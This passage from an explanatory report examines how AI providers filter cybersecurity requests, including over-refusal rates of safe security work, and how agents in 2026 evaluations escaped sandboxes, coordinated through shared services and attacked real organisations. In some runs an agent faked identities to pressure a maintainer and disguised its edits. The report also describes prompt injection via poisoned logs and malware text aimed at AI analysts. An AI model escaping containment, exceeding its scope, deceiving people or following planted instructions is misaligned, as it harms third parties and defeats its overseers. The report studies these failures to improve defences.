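| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer supplies | Non-expert | Expert with ten years' experience or more |
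| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve protection | Negligible | Essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Extremely rare or never | Extremely common |

One of the paper's examples illustrates the first dimension with three requests on the same topic, each leaving less work for the attacker. If a user asks the model to scan private code for common flaws, the model's contribution to an attack is minimal. If the user also asks for an exploit for anything found, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the user then asks the model to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model is doing nearly the whole attack.

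The technical complexity of a request can be a reason both for and against answering it. An expert answer helps a novice attacker more than a simple one would, but it also helps a novice defender, such as the only IT employee at a school.

The framework doesn't specify which requests to allow, but the paper gives three sample policies that differ in strictness. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, and it ignores the other dimensions. The other two use all five. For example, two requests might both contribute meaningfully to an attack, carry medium offensive risk and have significant defensive benefit, but one is common among honest users and the other is unusual. The strictest policy refuses both, the middle policy allows only the common one, and the most permissive allows both.

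When a provider judges requests by their content, users can't change the decision by lying about who they are. But this approach depends on ratings that are partly subjective. For instance, experienced annotators disagreed about how much expertise one data-extraction task required. A provider would still have to build a classifier to assign the ratings automatically. An attacker can also split an attack into small requests that each contribute little, and a provider can only notice this by looking across requests.

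No rating can distinguish the volunteer from an attacker who sends the same request, so Linder and colleagues suggest different policies for users at different levels of verification.

### One vulnerability at three levels of access

OpenAI's trusted access works roughly this way, and the company published an example in May. A user asked for a working proof of concept, with documentation, for a flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw had been public since the previous December.

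With default access, GPT-5.5 either was blocked or declined to write the exploit and instead offered tools for finding affected versions, rules for searching logs, and documentation on the fix. With trusted access, the same model built a small vulnerable server, wrote a demonstration that worked against it, and documented how to fix the flaw.

The user then asked to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, wrote a program to run the test on the live site and confirmed that it worked against the local test server.

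At the middle level, OpenAI allowed users to show that a flaw is real in a closed setting, but not to exploit it on a system that somebody may depend on. This fits the content-based approach fairly well, since a live test would complete much more of an attack. At the highest level, this limit did not apply. GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead with a request that gave only a web address and no evidence that the owner had agreed. Its filters were no longer checking permission, so preventing misuse depended on OpenAI having approved the right user and on that user staying within scope.

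OpenAI chose these examples to explain its programme. They show how it wants the models to behave, but not how often the models behave that way. The flaw was already public and a fix was available, so the examples also don't show how the models would respond, at each of the three levels, to requests about a flaw that nobody else knew about.

### How well current models tell requests apart

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a larger independent test that appeared in November, has 430 tasks built from known vulnerabilities and hacking-competition challenges. Each task has three phases. In the analysis phase, the model gets source code and must find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept phase, it also gets a description of the flaw and must produce a minimal demonstration. In the exploit phase, it must achieve something an attacker would want, such as running code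 on the target or retrieving private data. Each phase starts afresh, which gives 1,290 separate requests.

The researchers treated all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Some proofs of concept are far more useful to attackers than others, so three security experts gave each one a misuse score from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would leave an attacker less work to do. A file that only crashes the image library would score 1, while a proof of concept that lets its user run commands on someone else's server would score 4. The study counted scores of 1 and 2 as safe and the rest as risky, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

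To test whether the score measured anything real, the researchers gave two models finished proofs of concept and asked them to develop exploits. On the 27 tasks with a score of 4, the first model succeeded on 26 with the proof of concept, up from 15 without it, and the second succeeded on 26, up from 21. On the 24 tasks with a score of 3, the first model's successes rose from 14 to 17 and the second's from 11 to 18. The experts agreed on the exact score in only about half of their paired ratings, but they agreed on whether the task was safe or risky in 82% of pairs. The division between safe and risky tasks therefore seems reliable enough to use, although any single label may be wrong.

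The researchers tested ten models, including seven closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which people can use only through a company's service. Five of the closed models refused every request for an exploit or a proof of concept, including 157 requests for low-risk proofs of concept. Of these five, GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 analysis requests, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half. The five models refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests, which comprise analysis and low-risk proofs of concept.

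The other two closed models answered some proof-of-concept requests but were poor at choosing which. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the low-risk requests and 13% of the high-risk ones, so it did refuse high-risk requests more often, as it should. Claude Opus 4.8 did the reverse, refusing 93% of the low-risk requests and only 76% of the high-risk ones. Security requests that Fable 5.2 blocks are passed to Opus 4.8, so the volunteer might well still not get the crash file.

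The last three were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them on their own computers. Together they refused 15 of 3,870 requests. They completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's models refuse to help an attacker, the attacker can therefore still get a good deal of help from these open-weight models.

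Provider filters and transfers to weaker models accounted for 99.5% of refusals by closed models, and the models themselves declined in only 28 cases. The study counted a transfer as a refusal even though the weaker model might have helped the user, so its figures probably overstate how much help defenders lose with Opus 5.5.

A filter that intervenes late in an agent's work can withhold the final reply but still leave the attacker with what the agent has already produced. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were almost all immediate, but Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (small pieces of text) before refusing. In twelve cases, Saebo and colleagues found a working proof of concept or exploit in the agent's files after Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had refused.

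The researchers also tested whether models respond differently when users explain who they are and why they are asking. They took 50 tasks and added an opening that presented the user as a student with a lab assignment, a security engineer testing the company's own software, a penetration tester with written authorisation, or someone running a benchmark. Three of the five models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 accepted 53% of safe requests without an opening and between 37% and 51% with one, depending on the opening. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without an opening, but only 20.8% with one of the openings. Such an explanation can thus make one model less likely to help an honest user and another more likely to help an attacker, which is a good reason for providers to rely on what they know about the account instead.

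The study tested each request only once per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance. It also didn't compare ordinary accounts with vetted ones, and its labels suit a model open to the public. Many of the 703 "risky" requests would be normal work for a penetration tester with a contract.

### Why most flags are false alarms

If malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate ones. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are malicious, and its classifier detects 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. Suppose it also applies the same classifier to a million requests from vetted users, of which only 0.01% are malicious. All these numbers are illustrative.

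| | Public users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Malicious requests flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 19,980 | 19,998 |
| Share of flags that are malicious | 4.7% | 0.5% |

The classifier raises about 20 false alarms for every attacker it catches among public users, and about 200 among vetted users. It is equally accurate in both groups, but vetting has removed most of the attackers and left nearly all the legitimate users the classifier flags by mistake.

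A classifier scores each request, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a request is flagged. Suppose that raising the threshold reduces detection from 99% to 90% and false alarms from 2% to 0.2%. Among public users, the classifier then misses 90 more malicious requests and wrongly flags about 18,000 fewer legitimate ones, or roughly 200 fewer false refusals for each extra miss. Among vetted users, it misses only nine more and again wrongly flags about 18,000 fewer, or roughly 2,000 fewer false refusals for each extra miss. If the provider thinks that one missed malicious request does as much harm as 1,000 false refusals, it should keep the lower threshold for the public and use the higher one for vetted users.

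That conclusion depends on the harm being the same in both groups. An attacker who has passed vetting may have access to a more capable model, and a single answer could do much more damage. If a miss were as bad as 10,000 false refusals, the strict threshold would be right for vetted users too. This may be why OpenAI gives Daybreak Blue members fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

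A false alarm rate of 2% also understates the effect on security work, because false alarms aren't spread evenly across requests. If 50,000 of the million public requests concern security, and nearly all the false alarms are among them, the filter blocks about 40% of legitimate security requests. People who never ask about security would rarely be blocked. False alarms are also more disruptive for agents, because one task can involve many requests. If each of 50 requests has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is 64%.

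### When filters stop an investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in by autonomous AI agents that turned out to have come from an OpenAI evaluation. The responders wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code.

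The responders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own infrastructure. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while Hugging Face says such work would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

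The students in the competition had met no refusals when they asked for log analysis. Filters have more trouble with evidence from a real intrusion, because the material is dangerous even when the question is harmless. Someone applying the content-based framework would probably have rated this request as low risk, because a timeline of a past attack does little to advance a new one. A filter gets such cases wrong when it reacts to the material given to the model rather than to what the answer would enable.

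Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. Cisco's security researchers have made a similar case. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that restrictive models slow down incident response and that organisations should have more control over the AI they use to defend themselves. Running a model in-house is sensible for companies with the hardware and staff, but a small hospital would do better to have a security firm on call that already has trusted access.

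The same problem affects smaller jobs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for simple flaws in the developer's own project. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished with GLM 5.3, another open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on systems the user owns or operates, and states that a block doesn't in itself mean someone has broken the rules. Permission therefore depends on who owns the code, which a filter usually can't determine. This is one person's account and doesn't identify the Claude model involved, but it drew more than 500 votes on the technology forum Hacker News.

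### The case for strict defaults

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it considers likely to be benign, and calls this a "safety margin". It does this partly because classifiers make mistakes, so one set to block only dangerous requests would let some of them through. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow range of behaviour, so if the filter blocks well beyond what is dangerous, someone who gets a little way past it may still reach nothing harmful.

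For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the false refusals to frustrate users and accepted that to give the public the model's other abilities. Without its safeguards, Fable would give anyone the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users of Mythos.

The jailbreak that led to the US government's directive in June shows both the value of the margin and how it can grow too large. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had reached the margin but not the dangerous abilities beyond it.

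Anthropic tightened the filter anyway, with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Tightening the filter may have helped Anthropic get its models back online, but it probably did little to hinder attackers.

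The case for strictness is stronger when a model can do something that no freely available model can, because a refusal then denies attackers that help. For routine work that open-weight models do well, a refusal mostly sends attackers and defenders to other models, and defenders may have more trouble switching if their employer has approved only one provider.

Strict filters are also justified only if they are hard to get past, and outside tests suggest that some are. In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four companies' flagship models on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. They looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of these areas, and found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many for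 the other two models. The cost of finding such a jailbreak differed by more than a hundredfold between companies.

Timm and colleagues warn that passing their test doesn't make a model secure, because they left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. They also note that an attacker who fails with one company's model can move on to another's, so the weakest filters limit how much the strong ones achieve. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's summary of the centre's opinion.

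Robust filters have so far come with many false refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood FAR.AI's tests, refused every risky request in CyberDualEval but also about 44% of the safe ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra also refused every risky request but only 28% of the safe ones, so a model can refuse fewer safe requests without answering more risky ones.

Anthropic says it has made similar progress. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that users of Fable 5.1 would set off the safeguards less often. Pogorelec reports that when Anthropic first tried Fable 5.2 in its own products, blocks fell by about 55% from the level under Fable 5.1, and cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

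Both claims could easily be true. In the example with a million public requests, the classifier raised 20,970 flags, of which only 990 were correct. A provider could remove 60% of those flags without losing any correct ones. If it also lost 100 correct ones, the total number of blocks would be almost the same. The fall in blocks is good for defenders, but it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 stops as many attackers as its predecessor. Finding that out would take another test like FAR.AI's July test of Fable 5.

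## Keeping an agent to systems it may touch

Filters check requests and answers, but an agent also logs in to machines, runs programs and changes settings. A legitimate request can lead it to a computer that belongs to somebody else. Suppose the bank asks an agent to test its website, which loads its chat window from another company's server. The provider has vetted the bank and the request is ordinary, but the agent may attack the chat server only in ways the other company has agreed to.

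### What permission consists of

Only a system's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can give permission to attack it. A tester hired by a bank can ask it to place a code word in its website's settings, which only someone who controls the site can do. This doesn't prove ownership, since an intruder who had taken over the site could do it too, so the tester also needs a signature from someone entitled to speak for the bank. Much of the bank's software also runs on rented computers, and the company that owns them may have its own rules about testing, so the tester sometimes needs that company's consent as well.

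The signed document sets the scope by listing the exact addresses and accounts that the tester may attack. A phrase like "the bank's systems" would leave it unclear whether the chat window is included. The document also lists the allowed actions. The bank might let the tester guess passwords but not overload the website, trick staff or copy real clients' records. An expiry date matters partly because cloud companies reassign internet addresses. An address that the bank rented in March could be rented to a florist by May, and a tester working from the old list would then be attacking the florist.

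Even a carefully written scope can't cover everywhere the work will lead. In one of the CISA tests described earlier, the team found a route from the organisation's network into an outside partner's systems. A human tester who finds such a route can stop and call someone, but an agent will stop only if it follows an instruction to stop or if something blocks it.

### Instructions and barriers

Telling an agent its scope takes almost no effort, and it can cover limits that are hard to build into a network, such as "stop if you find client data". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Under these rules, every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet",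 rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the connection open, an agent given only the claim has no instruction to stay off the internet.

But instructions work only if the model follows them. Barriers outside the model still hold when the model misreads or ignores its scope. The most basic is a firewall that allows connections only to the listed addresses. The firewall has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, because an agent that gains control of its own machine could otherwise rewrite the rules. It also has to account for indirect routes, since an agent that can reach a service with internet access may be able to get out through that service.

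Credentials are another barrier. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. The bank can issue a credential that opens one server and expires after an hour, so a copy left in a file is soon useless. The expiry does not limit damage done within that hour. Each agent should also have its own account, which no person or other agent uses. If agents share an account, each has all the access that any of them needs. Separate accounts also let the bank tell which agent did what and cut off one without stopping the rest.

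These barriers provide only coarse control. A firewall can block an address, but it generally can't detect when the agent misuses an allowed one. The bank can require a person's approval for actions that are sometimes right but very damaging when wrong.

### An agent that responds to break-ins

Suppose the bank runs an agent overnight to respond to intrusions. Its rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule | How the bank enforces it |
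|---|---|---|
| Read security logs | No approval needed | The agent's account can read logs but not change or delete them |
| Isolate a staff laptop | No approval needed, but the agent must notify the security team | The isolation tool works only on laptops, and on at most five an hour |
| Disable an administrator's account | A person must approve first | The account system acts only after the engineer on call has confirmed through a separate login |
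| Connect to a supplier's network | Never | The firewall blocks it, and the agent has no supplier credentials |

The agent sees in the logs that a laptop in the bank's accounts department is sending files to an unfamiliar address. It isolates the laptop, which can then communicate only with the security team. If the agent is wrong, one employee can't work until someone reconnects the laptop. The agent may isolate at most five laptops an hour, because the same mistake repeated on 3,000 laptops would close the bank.

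The agent then finds in the logs that someone used the laptop to log in as an administrator. It asks the engineer on call for approval to disable that account. Its request includes the relevant log entries, a list of what would stop working and the steps for undoing the change. While it waits, the agent can keep reading logs, which needs no approval. The logs contain clients' data, though, so the agent may not use them however it likes, and the firewall also limits where it can send what it reads.

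Finally, the agent finds that the intruder came in through the supplier that services the bank's cash machines. Following the trail into the supplier's network might be useful, but the bank can't give permission on the supplier's behalf. To the supplier, an unknown agent probing its systems would look like another intruder. The agent writes up its findings, and a person at the bank calls the supplier.

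### When a person should approve

An intruder can use the time that approval takes. Suppose the agent asks to disable 100 administrators' accounts over several years and is right about 90 of them. The engineer catches eight of the ten mistakes but takes 15 minutes to answer each request, which gives 90 real intruders that much longer to act. Requiring approval is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 11 times as much harm as a 15-minute delay in stopping an intruder.

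I made up these numbers, but the comparison helps explain why the rules differ. If the agent wrongly isolates a laptop, one person loses a few hours, while malware can spread a long way in 15 minutes, so asking for approval would probably do more harm than good. Disabling an administrator's account by mistake could lock out the only person able to repair the payment system. The decision is still close, because an intruder with an administrator's powers can also do a great deal in 15 minutes. One compromise is to let the agent suspend the account at once, but have the suspension end automatically unless the engineer confirms it.

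The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for this in its own research systems. OpenAI staff who receive one of the most severe alerts about a model's behaviour should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Reviewers also get used to approving requests. An engineer who receives 60 requests a night and rejects one a month will probably stop reading them closely. If the engineer in the example caught only two of the ten mistakes, a wrong action would have to be 45 times as harmful as the delay to justify asking. Anthropic found a similar problem with automated warnings about flawed training tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left those tasks in use too long.

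The bank can keep the engineer's attention by asking for approval less often. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional mode in which another model reviews actions that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Anthropic has a similar feature called auto mode. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) estimates that auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents in the company's own tests.

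A reviewer also needs the evidence, not just the agent's explanation of it. During one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran an automated monitor over the model's written reasoning, the monitor concluded that nothing real was at stake, and a tired engineer reading the same reasoning could conclude the same.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

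In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had gone beyond the scope of security tests and acted against real organisations. To measure how well the models could attack, the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. The public doesn't get models without these classifiers, but the incidents are more relevant to vetted organisations with trusted access, which can use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

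OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. OpenAI assumed that the agents could reach neither the internet nor each other. But they could reach Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally to supply them with software packages. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to get online. They also used the service to leave messages for each other, which was possible because it didn't keep different agents' activity separate.

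OpenAI's technical report lists several warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, partly by using a credential many of them shared. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new work and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back online the next day and soon had a new message board.

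Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name, and took over an application that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew the source. OpenAI's alert came three days later and concerned activity inside its own network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised some as ones it had already replaced.

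OpenAI was responsible for the shared credential, the poorly separated service and the decision to restart. It had also set tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. But the agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, and some kept going after recognising that Hugging Face was outside their task. Others recognised the attack as wrong and refused to take part. One agent hesitated over harming real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. An approval system therefore needs a channel that agents can't write to.

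METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seemed to seek information about how the automated scorer worked more than the answers themselves. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

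METR's only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says the text notes any important removal. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the counts may be somewhat wrong. But OpenAI's own account matches METR's on the main events.

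OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network limits, so that a failure in one layer shouldn't give the code access to the internet. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in evaluations. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

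### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an organisation unconnected to the test. The security firm Irregular had built the test environment. Anthropic assumed the environment was sealed off and told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

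Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real web address. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, where Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further in. A third model, built for internal research, couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

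The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, because it generally checked only a sample of such runs, after they had finished.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to mistakes in the set-up. The connection was open, the prompts didn't state which systems were in scope, and a fictional company had a real company's name. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models, also working in Irregular's environment, attacked a real website after a similar clash of names.

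By September, Anthropic had revised its view of how much the set-up explained the attacks. It reran the models from various points in the original runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic made it clearer that the network was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but I am less sure that it would have stopped Mythos 5.

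The research model had stopped on its own when it identified its target as real. It carried on in most of the reruns, so the time it stopped offers little reassurance. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The company signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to records and staff.

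Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now has a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the run and alerts a person. Its rules require outside testers to use a sandbox with no internet access by default and to check the sandbox before every evaluation. Testers must also confirm that the task has a solution and have the model try to escape beforehand under close supervision.

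### The AI Security Institute's August report

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't say how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Nothing outside the models blocked attacks on third parties while allowing tool downloads.

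In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside their scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

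AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. The maintainer had not agreed to any of this. The image library's two volunteers could be in the same position and might be less careful at the end of a long day.

AISI's security team noticed the agents' activity on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The institute had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

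A configuration error also explains part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look unsolvable unless the agent left its scope, but agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI deliberately gave the agents an open internet connection, and says it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved. I would put more of the blame on the model here than in Anthropic's cases. The prompt didn't forbid deceiving people on the internet, but we wouldn't expect to have to tell a human tester not to do that.

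AISI said it would restrict network access in its cyber ranges, watch tests as they run, and require a specific reason for any internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report on AISI's website, confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

### How well newer models stay in scope

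To test whether its newer models behave better, Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, the test can't show how often they would take such actions on a real network.

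During external testing before its release in September, Mythos 5.1 got past one real barrier by using a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Tests on ordinary tasks are probably a better guide for most customers. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, though they misused what they found far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, including a description of the sandbox and its rules, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. OpenAI reports that, in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when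 they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software.

Telling models their limits evidently helps a lot. But even a 96% reduction would lower the rate from one case in three to about one in 75, and a company may run thousands of agents. The rate in real use should be lower, because few real tasks will be as tempting as these tests, but the bank would still want the firewall.

The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2, released in November, are encouraging but hard to interpret. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found the model less inclined than before to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. It may also be better at recognising a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that an internal sense of being tested had shaped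 a significant choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. If it made the model more careful, the sandbox tests could understate its inclination to escape when it doesn't sense a test.

An independent review could help settle whether Mythos 5.2 will stay inside a sandbox. METR (2026) examined the model before its release, but under an agreement to assess how well it could do AI research, so the review provides little evidence on this question.

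## Hostile instructions in the data an agent reads

During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent took another agent's message as permission to attack. An outsider can exploit the same weakness through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in data so that a model reading the data follows them. This works because a model receives its owner's instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. A firewall still limits which systems the agent can reach, but an outsider may control what the agent does within those limits.

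Any agent that reads email or web pages runs this risk, but defensive agents run more of it because attackers wrote much of what they have to read. A shopping assistant can avoid suspicious websites, while an agent that investigates attacks has to open suspicious material. For example, a web server's log records the page a visitor requested, the browser's name and any username tried, all of which the visitor controls. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an attacker needs no access to the defender's systems to plant instructions in the log, because the defender routinely logs hostile requests.

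Other evidence can also contain hostile instructions. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of AI tools that detect phishing, found that text invisible to a person visiting a fake login page could mislead the detectors, including on real phishing sites. Attackers can also put instructions in the text inside malware or in source code comments, which a model reads even though they don't affect how the program runs.

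### From a log entry to a missed alert

Suppose an attacker is guessing passwords on the bank's website hundreds of times a minute. In one attempt, the attacker fills the username box with a sentence claiming that the bank's security team is running these logins as a test. The website rejects the login and records the username exactly as typed.

The bank's overnight agent then reads the log to decide which events deserve an alert. The same batch of text contains the failed logins, which point to an attack, and the sentence with an innocent explanation for them. If the agent relies on that sentence, it labels the activity harmless and closes the alert, and the engineer on call sees nothing. None of the bank's barriers stops this, because the agent has only read logs and rated an event, which it may do without approval.

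Pandey and Bhujang tried attacks like this on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, using 120 artificial malicious log entries for each combination of attack, task and defence. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an entry labelled benign, but false claims of authority did so for 68% of entries when the model had no special defences. Summaries were more vulnerable than labels. Text that imitated the log's structure distorted 96% of summaries, usually by making the model omit the attack or play it down. The summaries almost never called the activity benign, so a bank that checked only for that word would have missed the problem.

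An agent that can act may do more damage. It could leak a password from a memory dump by including it in a web request. It could take the wrong containment action, such as cutting off the laptop of the engineer investigating the intruder. It could also give a false all-clear, which ends an investigation while the intruder is still inside. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a conference poster from the software company Salesforce, also describes decoy investigations and text that stops an agent from reaching any conclusion.

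The security startup Tenet demonstrated several of these harms in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, a Cloudflare firewall blocked Tenet's hostile request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the event, the agent followed the instructions planted in the log, pointed the organisation's web domain at a server the attacker controlled, and reported the problem as resolved. The attack worked nine times out of ten. In another demonstration, a fake alert led Claude Code to give away cloud credentials. Tenet sells protection against such attacks, and its laboratory tests don't show how often real attackers succeed.

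### Attempts outside the laboratory

Real attackers have started putting text in malware to disrupt analysis by AI. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware for Apple computers that the research group links, with high confidence, to North Korea-aligned activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and similar failures. They are meant to make an AI analyst abandon its analysis by making its session appear to be breaking down. SentinelLABS reports no case in which this worked. It traces the technique to a Windows prototype that the security company Check Point described in 2025.

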